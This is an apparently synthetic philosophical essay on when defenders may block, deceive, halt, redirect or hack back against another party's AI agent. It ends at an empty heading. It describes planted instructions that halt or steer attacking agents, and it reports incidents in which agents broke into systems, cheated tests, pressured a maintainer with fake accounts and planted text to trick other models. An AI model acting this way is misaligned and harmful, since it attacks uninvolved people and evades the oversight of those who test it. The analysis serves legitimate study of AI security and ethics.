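# When One May Disable or Deceive Another Party's AI Agent in Self-Defence

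## Agents, operators and the forms of defensive interference

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task someone has set it. Most current agents combine a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, with software that turns the model's output into commands, web requests, payments or messages. Companies and individuals use them to write code, book travel and answer customers. Some agents also harm people who never chose to deal with them, for instance by breaking into a company's computers. People facing such an agent can block it, deceive it, turn it against whoever sent it, or break into the computers it runs on. Whether they may do so is a question in the ethics of self-defence, where philosophers have mostly discussed cases involving gunmen, runaway trolleys and people falling down wells.

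### What an agent is and who stands behind it

There is no generally agreed definition of "agent". For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required a system to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal such as "make money" into steps, change things in its environment through tools, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step guidance and have write access to a computer.

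An agent works in a loop. It plans an action, carries it out, reads the response and plans again, until it reaches its goal or runs out of time or money. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes this loop for agents that attack computer systems. A defender can interfere at the reading step, because an agent that breaks into a server has to read whatever the server returns, and the server's owner decides what that is.

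The loop also explains how an agent can cause harm that nobody chose in detail. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares a model that drafts an email with an agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference. A person reads the draft and decides whether to send it, whereas the agent may search several airlines, enter the card details and buy the ticket before anyone checks what it has chosen.

An agent can involve up to three different parties. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and for whom it acts. The developer is the company that built the model inside it. The third is the owner of the machine from which the agent reaches its target, who may have no connection to the other two. Other sources divide these roles slightly differently. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish a principal who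 delegates the task, an agent provider and a model provider. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a "deployer", who uses a system "under its authority", from a "provider", who develops it and puts it on the market. One company can be both deployer and provider. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, classifies a firm that tests its own model before release as the deployer in that test.

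In an intrusion in July 2026, the agent's developer was also its operator, but the agent worked from a third party's machine. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous agent had broken into its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the agent. The operator turned out to be OpenAI, which had been testing its own models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four days. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test by getting the solutions instead of solving the problem. Fortune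 (2026) reported that the agent had set up its base on an unsecured endpoint belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. That customer had neither built the agent nor sent it.

OpenAI did not set out to rob Hugging Face, and many harmful agents have operators who intend no harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) distinguishes operators who use an agent as a weapon from those whose agent does damage they did not want. Its examples of the latter include a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service, and a browsing agent that meets a hostile instruction on a web page and starts sending out data. Yao recounts a reported case from February 2026 in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The operator had reportedly given the agent wide freedom and did not review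 the post. In such cases it can be hard to say who committed the harmful act. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility lies with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour, the organisation that deployed the agent or the developer.

A third party harmed by an agent usually sees none of this. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed do not tell third parties by default that they are AI. According to Chocron and colleagues, the victim sees the traffic and the company hosting the model sees the account, but neither can connect the two alone.

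### Five forms of interference

Interference here means any defensive act against an agent. *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 report from George Washington University, ranked defences by their impact and risk, and much of that ranking depends on whether the effects stay inside the defender's network. Defences against agents can be ranked in the same way, but the distinction is less clear because text that never leaves the defender's server can change what happens on someone else's.

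**Blocking** is the most limited form of interference. The defender closes the vulnerability, revokes stolen credentials and refuses further connections. Hugging Face's published response was of this type: it fixed the flaw in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its keys. The operator loses access to something that was never theirs, along with the resources spent on the attempt. Most of the burden falls on the defender, though the new controls may also delay or exclude honest users.

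**Decoys** are false resources, such as a fake password or server, that a defender places to detect, delay or mislead an intruder. *APEX* (2026) says that an agent doing legitimate work has no reason to touch a decoy, and that a decoy works only while it passes for something real. The operator loses time, money spent on running the model, and secrecy, since touching the decoy raises an alarm. Pasquini and colleagues also treat the decoy as a check on intent, because anyone who exploits a planted flaw is probably hostile. Exploiting the flaw is good evidence of what the agent is doing, but much weaker evidence of what its operator wanted.

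A planted instruction is text that a defender leaves for an agent to read so that the agent stops or changes course. **Planted instructions that halt the agent** are called context bombs, after Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026). Tracebit, a security firm that sells decoys, hides a short string inside a decoy to trigger the safety rules that the developer trained into the model. The string may order the model to help make a biological weapon, in which case the model refuses and also stops following its earlier commands (Schneier, *Prompt Injections for Defense*, 2026). The method does not work on models without such safety rules. The operator loses the run, including any honest work the agent was doing at the time, but nothing on the operator's machines has to change.

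**Planted instructions that redirect the agent** leave it running but let the defender steer it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a fake security report that labels the real targets as decoys, so that the agent avoids them. Another text prompts the agent to disclose what access it has and what it is trying to do. Pasquini and colleagues built a trap that holds the agent in a loop of pointless actions and feeds it as much text as possible, which drives up the bill for the model. The operator loses control of a tool they are still paying for, and sometimes loses secrets as well. The account holder bears the loss, and may not be the person who wanted the attack.

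**Entry into the operator's machines** is the most far-reaching form of interference and the clearest case of hacking back, meaning a defensive act on computers that the defender does not own and has no permission to enter. The system that Pasquini and colleagues built can gain entry using only planted text, which leads the agent to open a remote connection from its own machine to the defender. The defender can then gather information about the attacker, seize the machine or use it to get further into the attacker's network. Redirection and entry may therefore begin with the same text, but they differ in where the defender ends up acting. The operator could lose everything on the machine, including files unrelated to the attack.

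Third parties may lose just as much. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* warns that attackers often work through cloud services and hijacked home routers, so a counter-attack may hit someone who did not know they were involved. If Hugging Face had attacked the machine the agent was using as its base, it would have hit Modal's customer.

### Liability, lesser evils and the limits on defence

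On the standard view in moral philosophy, harming people is wrong because they have a right not to be harmed. Any defence of defensive harm must explain why that right does not make the harm wrong. *Self-Defense* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021, revised September 2026) distinguishes two common explanations.

Suppose an attacker is trying to murder someone who can survive only by killing him. Philosophers say that the attacker is liable to be killed, meaning that he has no right against that harm in these circumstances, so the victim does not wrong him by imposing it. He has no grounds for complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back against the defence. Some writers say that he forfeited his right by attacking, others that the right never covered such a case. On either view, a person is liable only to a particular harm of a certain size, so someone can be liable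 to having an agent halted without being liable to having a server wiped.

Under the other explanation, the person harmed still has a right not to be harmed. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander turns it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. If that is permissible, it is because saving the five matters enough to override the workman's right. This is a lesser-evil justification, and it requires the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done. Because the workman still has his right, most people think his family should receive compensation.

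Philosophers disagree about whether the workman may defend himself even against a bystander who is acting rightly. A claim to compensation does not settle whether he may resist. In the encyclopedia's example, the state demolishes houses for a road scheme. The homeowners have a claim to payment, but it does not follow that they may stop the demolition by force.

What a defender owes an operator depends on whether the operator is liable to the harm. If the operator is liable to the loss of a day's computing, a defender who wastes it owes nothing. If the operator is not liable, the defender may still waste it to avert a much greater harm, but the operator then has a claim to compensation and perhaps a right to resist. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. Some accounts require a wrongful attitude, while others require only that the person knowingly deployed something risky.

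Liability in this sense differs from legal liability, which mostly concerns who pays afterwards. Gabison and Xian describe several grounds on which American courts could make an operator pay for damage an agent causes, including negligence in choosing or supervising it. The law may also impose vicarious liability, under which a principal answers for what an agent did within the scope of its work. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. None of this shows that the operator lost any right during the attack, since a person can owe damages for an accident without having been a fair target while it happened.

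American law on damaging someone's robot comes closer to the philosophers' question. In an interview published by GE, the law professor Michael Froomkin describes self-defence as a privilege that can defeat a claim for property damage. It applies only if the value of the machine is "in the neighborhood of" the value of the harm it threatens. As Froomkin states it, the test leaves out the owner's conduct, which can matter a great deal on a liability account.

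Necessity is one of two limits that apply even when the person harmed is liable. It requires the defender to use the least morally objectionable defence that is available and likely enough to work. If revoking a password would stop an intrusion as surely as seizing the operator's server, seizing the server is unnecessary. The chance of success also matters. In the encyclopedia's example, killing an attacker gives the victim a 90 per cent chance of survival and breaking his arm gives 10 per cent. Most people would allow the killing, but they might not if breaking his arm gave a 70 per cent chance.

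The "morally least costly" option can be more harmful than the alternatives. On an influential view, harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to anyone else, so a victim may break a villain's leg to avoid breaking his own arm. A company under attack might likewise choose between taking its own service offline for a day and running up a slightly larger bill for the operator. On this view, which option is necessary depends partly on whether the operator is liable, so the defender cannot decide just by adding up the losses.

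Philosophers also disagree about whether a defender who breaks this rule wrongs the attacker. Some hold that an attacker is liable only to harm the defender could not have avoided, so unnecessary harm wrongs even a guilty attacker. Others hold that the attacker's own conduct determines what he is liable to. On this view, unnecessary harm is still impermissible, but it does not wrong the attacker. If a defender wiped a thief's server for no good reason, the thief would have a complaint only on the first view.

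Proportionality limits how much harm a defence may do for the good it achieves, even when no milder defence exists. Killing someone to prevent a slap, for example, is disproportionate. The limit has two versions. Narrow proportionality governs harm to people who are liable, and it can allow the defender to do more harm than the attacker threatened. Wide proportionality governs harm to people who are not liable. It is far stricter, because these people keep their right not to be harmed and the good achieved has to outweigh that right. If a victim throws a grenade that injures both the attacker and a passer-by, the attacker's injuries fall under the narrow test and the passer-by's under the wide one. A counter-attack that takes down both a thief's server and a neighbour's website needs the same two assessments.

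Almost all the examples in this literature involve death or serious injury. Agents and their operators usually stand to lose money, data, working time or the use of a machine. Rights over such things are weaker than the right not to be killed, so it may take less to override them. The defender often has less at stake too, though an agent inside a hospital's systems could put lives at risk.

### Four operators

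The theories can be compared using four hypothetical cases that differ only in the operator. In each, the operator's agent uses a leaked password to get into the same company's servers and starts copying customer records.

The **thief** sends the agent to steal the records. Chocron and colleagues cite a real case in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets.

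The **careless firm** runs its agent for an honest purpose, collecting market prices, and does not want anyone's customer records. It has switched off the agent's safeguards because they slowed the work, and it has ignored warnings that the agent was trying passwords on other companies' sites.

The **careful firm** has set its agent the same honest task and has taken every reasonable precaution. It has kept the safeguards on, restricted what the agent can access and assigned staff to monitor it. The firm knows that any agent still carries a small risk. Despite these precautions, its agent attacks a stranger.

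The **hijacked user** owns a legitimate agent that sorts her email and pays her bills. The agent read a web page containing an outsider's hidden instructions and now acts for the outsider without her knowledge. The word "operator" does not fit her neatly, because she runs and pays for an agent that is acting for someone else.

OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face intrusion was closer to that of either the careless firm or the careful one, depending on the precautions it took and the warnings it had. It did not resemble the role of the thief or the hijacked user.

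The company under attack sees the same log entries in all four cases. It can block the agent, lay decoys, halt it, redirect it or enter the machines that run it. Which of these may it do against each of the four operators? Where the company may act, has the operator lost the right to complain, or does the operator keep it and have a claim to compensation?

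## Whether the agent itself can be liable, or is only a tool

The company whose records are being taken can see the agent but cannot tell which of the four operators is behind it. If the agent itself lost a right by attacking, the company would have the same justification for stopping it whether the thief or the careful firm operated it. The operator might still have a complaint. Similarly, when a robber drives a borrowed car at someone, the victim may wreck the car to stop him, and the car's owner might have a complaint even though the robber has none.

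Whether an agent can lose rights depends on what sort of thing it is. It may be property, in which case interference can wrong only its operator or other people. It may resemble an innocent threat, someone who endangers another without being morally responsible for it. Or it may be a wrongdoer, responsible for its own attack.

### Dangerous property

A hammer has no rights to lose, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is liable. There is a good case for treating agents the same way. An agent is a program that someone pays to run, and it acts only because a developer trained its model and an operator gave it a task. When it causes damage, only people can repair the damage or pay for it. Treating the agent as a wrongdoer would also give operators an excuse. On this view, a company that halts an agent may wrong the operator, the machine's owner or an honest user, but it cannot wrong the agent.

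American lawyers have approached robots in much the same way. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, think it obvious that people may, in most cases, use force against a robot that physically attacks them. They concentrate on trespass, especially by drones, and on robots that people suspect of spying, where a mistaken suspicion can still be legally reasonable. They argue for a broad right of self-help in defence of privacy, according to *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on "Self-Defense Against Robots"*, the University of Miami School of Law's summary of an earlier version. They also identify seven problems in the law, all involving uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. Their remedies include a ban on arming robots and clearer notice of each robot's capabilities. A company reading its server logs faces similar uncertainty because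 it cannot tell what else the agent can access.

One set of proposed rules, described in a post for Reason, would cover any robot that might threaten life, property or privacy, whether autonomous or remotely controlled. A homeowner's right to disable the machine would not depend on who or what chose its path, which makes sense if the machine is property either way.

The value test that Froomkin described to GE has the odd result that people have less right to damage a drone the fancier it looks. Applied to software, the test would usually favour the defender. When a run is halted, its operator loses some computing fees and work, which are worth little compared with a stolen customer database. The test would give much more protection to a server that also held the operator's own files.

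In practice, people who shoot at drones have had less freedom than Froomkin and Colangelo would like. Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* quotes the law scholar Ryan Calo, who says that tort law generally disfavours self-help and that someone who destroys a drone risks a counterclaim unless it physically threatens a person, or perhaps property. In a New Jersey case that Reason mentions, the shooter faced charges of criminal mischief and possessing a weapon for an unlawful purpose. In *Joe v. McBay*, a small-claims court in Stanislaus County, California, found that McBay had acted unreasonably in having his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, whether or not it was over McBay's land, though Froomkin and Colangelo think the location matters.

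The drone cases are an imperfect guide to software. A company that halts an agent on its own server doesn't fire a gun or destroy the operator's hardware. Breaking into the operator's machine is more like following a drone back to its operator's home.

The property view fits the law well, but the case of the careful firm is a problem for it. The firm took every precaution, and the agent, as a tool, cannot do wrong. If nobody has violated the company's rights, the theft is morally equivalent to storm damage, and it is hard to say why the firm should bear the loss from stopping it.

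### Falling stones and falling people

Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of self-defence avoids this problem because she holds that someone can violate a right without doing anything. In the standard example, the wind blows a woman down a well. If she lands on the man trapped at the bottom, he will die and she will survive. He can save himself only by vaporising her with a ray gun.

Thomson held that the man may kill the woman to save himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her reasoning is that the woman has no right to kill the man, so she has a duty not to kill him. If she lands on him, she fails in that duty and violates his right. Because she will violate his right unless he stops her, she has no right against his killing her. This is called the causal account of liability because it does not depend on what she intends, knows or chooses.

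An agent copying customer records seems to fit the same pattern. It has no right to take them, and it will violate the company's rights unless the company stops it. This applies equally to a thief's agent and to a user's agent that has been hijacked, because it does not matter how the threat arose.

A stone falling down the well has no right to kill the man either, so Thomson's reasoning implies that the stone has a duty not to kill him and violates his right by landing on him. Several philosophers, including Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka, think this implication shows that her account is wrong.

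Frances Kamm's work suggests a reply. If only moral agents have rights, then anyone who thinks the falling woman has a right to life must also think she is a moral agent. Thomson can therefore restrict her account to moral agents, which excludes stones. The idea that someone can fail in a duty without acting is also less strange than it sounds. A person who promises to meet a friend for lunch and forgets has failed in a duty, even though she had no control over forgetting.

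The reply does not answer another objection to Thomson, which concerns people who are merely in the way. Someone who maliciously blocks a victim's escape from a fire seems liable to defensive harm. If agency is irrelevant, someone who blocks the escape by accident should be liable too, but Thomson did not think so.

Under Kamm's restriction, an AI agent's liability depends on whether it is a moral agent. Either way, the company does not wrong the agent by halting it. If it is a moral agent, Thomson's argument applies and it is liable even if it is innocent. If it is not, it violates no rights, but it has none either, so the company may halt it as freely as it would smash a stone.

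Otsuka and McMahan would accept this only for things that have no rights. They think the falling woman is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, so she has the same protection. As McMahan (2018) describes the view, neither of them forfeits the right to life. Killing either is not the lesser evil, except perhaps where the person would soon die anyway. If agents had rights, an agent that was not responsible for its attack would keep them, and the company would need some other justification for harming it.

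Some philosophers think people may give their own interests extra weight, enough to permit a man with a ray gun to kill a woman falling toward him even though she is not liable. But she has the same permission, so she may defend herself against him. If an AI agent had rights, the same reasoning would let it resist being stopped in the middle of a burglary.

The falling woman is a poor model for an AI agent that tries passwords and changes its plan when they fail. The agent is closer to an "innocent aggressor", who forms a plan to attack but is not responsible for it because of, say, mind control or a drugged drink. *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber about Otsuka's work, distinguishes innocent aggressors from people who are dangerous only as physical objects. Otsuka's verdict is the same for both groups, which the post presents as counterintuitive.

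According to one argument, developed for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, AI systems are more like a stone than a person. To have duties, one must be able to recognise a moral demand, weigh it against others and care about getting the answer right. Existing AI systems cannot do this, so they have no duties. If violating a right always involves breaching a duty, they cannot violate rights either, even when they act with considerable independence. Programming a system to behave as though it had duties would not give it any, because following a rulebook differs from acting out of respect for someone's rights.

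This means that someone run over by a driverless car has neither simply had bad luck, as if struck by lightning, nor been hit by a reckless driver. The obvious response is to look for a person who breached a duty in building the system or setting it going. That works for the thief and the careless firm, but not obviously for the careful firm.

*Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* uses the term "non-autonomous intrusion" for behaviour that crosses a boundary defined by someone's rights, without that person's permission, but does not result from a sufficiently autonomous choice. The paper's example is an infant's behaviour. Such an intrusion is neither permissible nor impermissible. A company could therefore say, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, that the careful firm's agent had intruded in this sense. That would not settle whether the company may make the firm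 pay for the defence.

The argument against AI duties assumes that AI systems cannot recognise moral considerations. This is less obviously true of an agent built on a language model than of a car, because the agent can explain why hacking strangers is wrong. The important question is whether that ability affects what the agent does, and researchers have tested this.

### Sound mind, control and awareness

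Otsuka thinks a person is morally responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous, even if she is not to blame. These conditions are the most promising basis for the view that an AI agent can be a responsible wrongdoer, because they require neither malice nor a human body. An agent that plans a break-in, invents false identities and can explain why break-ins cause harm appears to meet all three.

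The best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

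In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted text. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no harm resulted. The model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

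In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in October. During long tasks, an agent periodically continues from a condensed summary of its history. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. In some runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access responded to its actions. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

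After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 attacked most consistently, but six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

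It is unclear whether Mythos 5 meets Otsuka's awareness condition, although this looks like the easiest of the conditions for it to meet, since it could say when asked that the attack was harmful. A direct question draws attention to the maintainer in a way that the task does not. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. A person can know something without thinking about it, as a burglar knows that someone lives in the house even if he never thinks about the residents while breaking in. It is much less clear that a model knows something whenever it would answer correctly if asked.

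Sometimes an agent has better grounds for its mistake. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the evaluation's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. At least at first, the models were like a man in one of McMahan's examples whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb. The man has no reason to think that a call is dangerous, so McMahan does not hold him responsible for the explosion.

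Control is a bigger obstacle. Mythos 5 could stop, and usually did when the summary included an instruction to stop, but the prospect of hurting someone did not make it stop. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated security exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60 per cent of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, attempted delivery in only 1 per cent of runs, and usually declined on the grounds that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

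Some models may therefore come closer than others to having the relevant kind of control. The researchers are cautious about this because the newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse in real work.

Whether Mythos 5 is of sound mind depends on how one interprets its mistakes. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that did not support its answer. In 90 per cent of responses it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. It sometimes argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. The researchers listed 15 such justifications, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did,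 so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

A person who convinced himself on evidence like this that his victims were actors would normally be responsible for what he did to them, because we would expect him to have known better. If training produced the bias in Mythos 5, the model looks more like a victim of mind control. But the comparison has limits, since people do not choose their upbringing either, and we do not always excuse their crimes because of it.

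The case for treating Mythos 5 as a responsible wrongdoer is weak, mainly because recognising the harm did so little to restrain it. The same finding supports a modified version of the argument that AI systems have no duties. Mythos 5 could identify the morally important fact when asked, which the original argument assumes AI systems cannot do, but this ability is not enough to give a system duties if it makes no difference to how the system acts. The evidence is limited because it comes from simulated cybersecurity tasks and relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning.

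Treating the agent as a responsible wrongdoer could make it harder for defenders to justify damaging its operator's property. The operator would then be an indirect contributor to the attack, like a person who passes poisoned arrows to an archer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which only the archer is liable, unless the others are working with him, and more moderate views that set stricter conditions for indirect contributors. If the agent is a tool, a thief who uses it against a company attacks the company as directly as if he had typed the commands himself.

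### If agents had interests of their own

A being can have interests without being responsible for anything. An infant has no duties, but it can suffer, and most people think it has rights. The Mythos 5 replays therefore do not settle whether anything can be good or bad for an agent. If things can be good or bad for it, a defender would have to consider the agent as well as the operator when choosing how to interfere.

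Halting an agent would probably be the least serious interference. For a being with interests, it would be more like sedation than death. Stopping a run doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and the run can resume later if the operator has saved the agent's notes.

A company that ends a run on its own server does not touch the model's weights, but a company that broke into the operator's machine could permanently erase memories the agent had built up over months. How bad that would be depends on what the agent is. Erasing the memories might be like causing amnesia if the agent is the model, but it might be more like killing the agent if the agent is the particular run together with its memories.

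Altering an agent is harder to compare with either. Redirecting an agent with a planted instruction may be worse for it than halting it, even though it keeps running. Doing the same to a person would be a form of mind control, and many people would rather be unconscious for an hour than spend it working for someone else against their will. A defender who could either halt or redirect the agent might therefore have to halt it under the necessity requirement. Halting also usually harms the operator less, because redirecting leaves the agent running outside the operator's control.

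The number of attackers would matter too. Most people think that someone attacked by a murderous gang may kill many of its members if necessary, though philosophers are less comfortable with this when the attackers are not fully to blame. An operator can easily start a thousand copies of an agent. If each copy had rights and none was responsible, the view that Otsuka and McMahan defend would require the company to weigh a thousand claims against its customer records. An operator could then protect an attack by launching more copies. This is a reason to doubt that each copy could have a strong right to keep running, even if agents have interests.

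The law does not currently recognise an AI agent's own interests. According to the University of Miami School of Law, Froomkin and Colangelo end by asking what the rules of self-defence against robots might imply about a robot's own right not to be harmed. A test based on the machine's value does little to answer this question, since it protects a robot only to the extent that the robot is worth something to its owner. If agents had interests, a cheap one would have as strong a claim not to be harmed as an expensive one.

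## The view that only a wrongful attitude makes an operator liable

If an AI agent has no rights to lose, any complaint about stopping it belongs to a person, usually the operator. Philosophers disagree about what an operator must have done to lose that complaint, and two of them set fairly demanding conditions. Kimberly Ferzan, a legal philosopher, argues in *Culpable Aggression* (2012) that attackers are liable to defensive force only if they are culpable. Quong, in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), does not require culpability but makes liability depend on whether the attacker treated someone as lacking a right that the person really had. Both views allow the company to act against the thief without owing him anything, but they can disagree about operators who meant no harm.

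### Blame as the condition

Ferzan's formula covers an aggressor who intends to kill purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and will succeed unless the defender kills him first. It also covers a bluffer who knows that his conduct may make a defender believe she faces such an attack, and who has no excuse for it, even if his gun is empty. Once aggressors are liable, their number doesn't matter, and outsiders may help only the defender.

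The formula is about killing, but it adapts easily to stolen records. The thief is plainly liable, and so is a prankster whose agent only pretends to copy the files. The careless firm is also liable, because it recklessly ignored the warnings about its agent.

If the warnings had sat unread in a junk folder, the firm would have been negligent instead. Ferzan's formula leaves out negligence, though other versions of the culpability account include it. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, quotes Quong's description of the account, on which negligent people can be fully culpable, but suggests that they may be less culpable than people who intend harm. Anyone who applies the account to AI agents has to decide whether negligence counts, because some operators never check what their agents are doing.

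The careful firm is not liable on any version of this view, since it took every reasonable precaution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find this too restrictive because it seems to leave victims defenceless against blameless threats. In this case, the company loses the same records whether or not anyone is to blame.

Christie, who defends the culpability account, replies that a victim may have other grounds for fighting back, such as a permission to give extra weight to her own life. This reply is easier to accept for agents than for gunmen. Blocking the agent takes nothing that the careful firm had a right to, and the company could justify halting the run as the lesser evil if it paid for the lost work. The account leaves the company without a justification only where the defence would harm the firm about as much as the agent would otherwise harm the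 company, as it might if the company broke into the firm's machines. Many people would think the company should not do that to a blameless firm anyway.

Quong also objects that the account exempts people who act under duress from liability. In his example, terrorists kidnap a man's son and threaten to torture and kill the boy unless the father kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks the father is clearly liable to defensive force even if we cannot blame him for obeying. The same problem would arise if criminals threatened an engineer's family to make her launch the theft. Christie answers that the father may be blameworthy even if people who would have done the same are in no position to blame him. He adds that criminal law does not usually accept duress as a defence to murder. This answer works well for the father but less well for the engineer, because most people would excuse her for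 stealing some records to save her family.

### The mistaken homeowner

Quong's main case against the culpability account involves an honest mistake. A man's car breaks down on a stormy night, and he knocks on the nearest door to ask for a phone. He does not know that his identical twin, a serial killer, has escaped from prison and is hiding nearby. The homeowner knows about the escaped killer, and the authorities have warned her that he attacks everyone he meets. She mistakes the visitor for the killer and lunges at him with a knife.

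The homeowner's evidence supports what she does, so on the culpability account she is not liable, even though the visitor has done nothing wrong. Quong thinks she is obviously liable. Her evidence could justify stabbing the visitor only on the assumption that he had lost his right not to be stabbed, and he had not lost it. More generally, on Quong's moral status account, people are liable when their evidence could justify what they do only on the assumption that someone lacks a right which that person in fact has.

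The test depends on the person's evidence, not her beliefs. If the homeowner decided, for no good reason, that the visitor had been drugged and was not responsible for his actions, Quong would still hold her liable, because her evidence indicated that he was a murderer. "Attitude" is therefore a loose word for what his account requires, since an attacker can fail to respect someone without feeling any disrespect.

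Quong contrasts the homeowner with a careful driver who loses control of her car in a freak accident. The benefits of careful driving justify its risks, so pedestrians have no right that other people refrain from it. The driver's decision to drive doesn't assume that anyone has lost a right, so Quong concludes that she is not liable.

This contrast may not hold. Quong protects the driver because pedestrians cannot reasonably demand that people give up careful driving. But it seems just as unreasonable to demand that the homeowner wait for an apparent murderer to strike first. If people's rights depend on what they can reasonably demand, perhaps the visitor never had a right against her defending herself. Bolinger likewise argues that some mistakes in self-defence are reasonable and do not violate the apparent aggressor's rights. She bases this on a fair distribution of the risk of unjust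 harm and uses social norms about signalling to fill in the details.

Christie doubts the example because someone who had received that warning would lock the door, and a visitor's resemblance to a murderer is weak grounds for stabbing him when he has shown no weapon. Readers who judge the homeowner liable may be reacting to her rashness. A better example could avoid this problem, but it wouldn't answer the objection about reasonable demands.

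### Recklessness and mistakes about danger

The thief easily fails Quong's test, because copying the records would be permissible only if the company and its customers had no right to keep them private. The careless firm closely resembles Quong's example of a man who drives too fast to get to the cinema. Quong argues that such driving could be permissible only if the pedestrians it endangers were liable to the harm. A firm that switches off safeguards to save time seems to treat strangers the same way.

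Christie objects that reckless acts could also be permissible for other reasons. If the firm's agent had been searching for a scarce antidote to save several lives, it might have been right to run it without safeguards, even though the company kept all its rights. So the wrongness of the actual run doesn't seem to depend on an assumption that the company lacked rights. Quong could reply that we should keep the other facts fixed, including that the agent was collecting market prices. But his own test asks us to imagine that innocent people were liable, and Christie sees no principled way to allow that change while ruling out others. The careless firm surely disregards other people more than the homeowner does, so this is a problem with Quong's explanation more than with his verdict.

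David Clark (2026) raises a different objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that people can become liable by being wrong about whether they are endangering anyone, not only by being wrong about who has which rights. The misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed are real examples of the first kind of mistake. A laboratory that reasonably believes its agent is sealed off thinks no outsider is in danger, so it does not assume that outsiders lack rights. On Quong's account, the laboratory therefore seems not to be liable when the agent attacks an outsider.

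Quong could accept this result. He discusses a man who flips a light switch and, without any way of knowing it, sets off an explosion that burns someone. Nobody can reasonably demand that people stop using light switches. The laboratory is harder to excuse, because what counts as foreseeable can depend on expertise. In another of Quong's cases, a man's phone has become a detonator, which only someone with an advanced degree in electronics could notice. Quong thinks the risk is not foreseeable to a man without the degree. A laboratory that tests hacking agents has the relevant expertise, so an unchecked network connection looks more like carelessness than bad luck. If the laboratory had checked properly and still been mistaken, Clark's objection would apply in full.

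Clark also points out that Quong's account exempts people who wrongly think they are choosing the lesser evil. Suppose an operator mistakenly believes that a hospital's systems are about to fail and that patients will die, so it sends an agent into those systems. The operator accepts that the hospital has a right to keep intruders out, but thinks the emergency overrides that right. It is hard to see why this mistake should exempt the operator from liability when the homeowner's mistake does not exempt her.

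### Whether running agents is like driving

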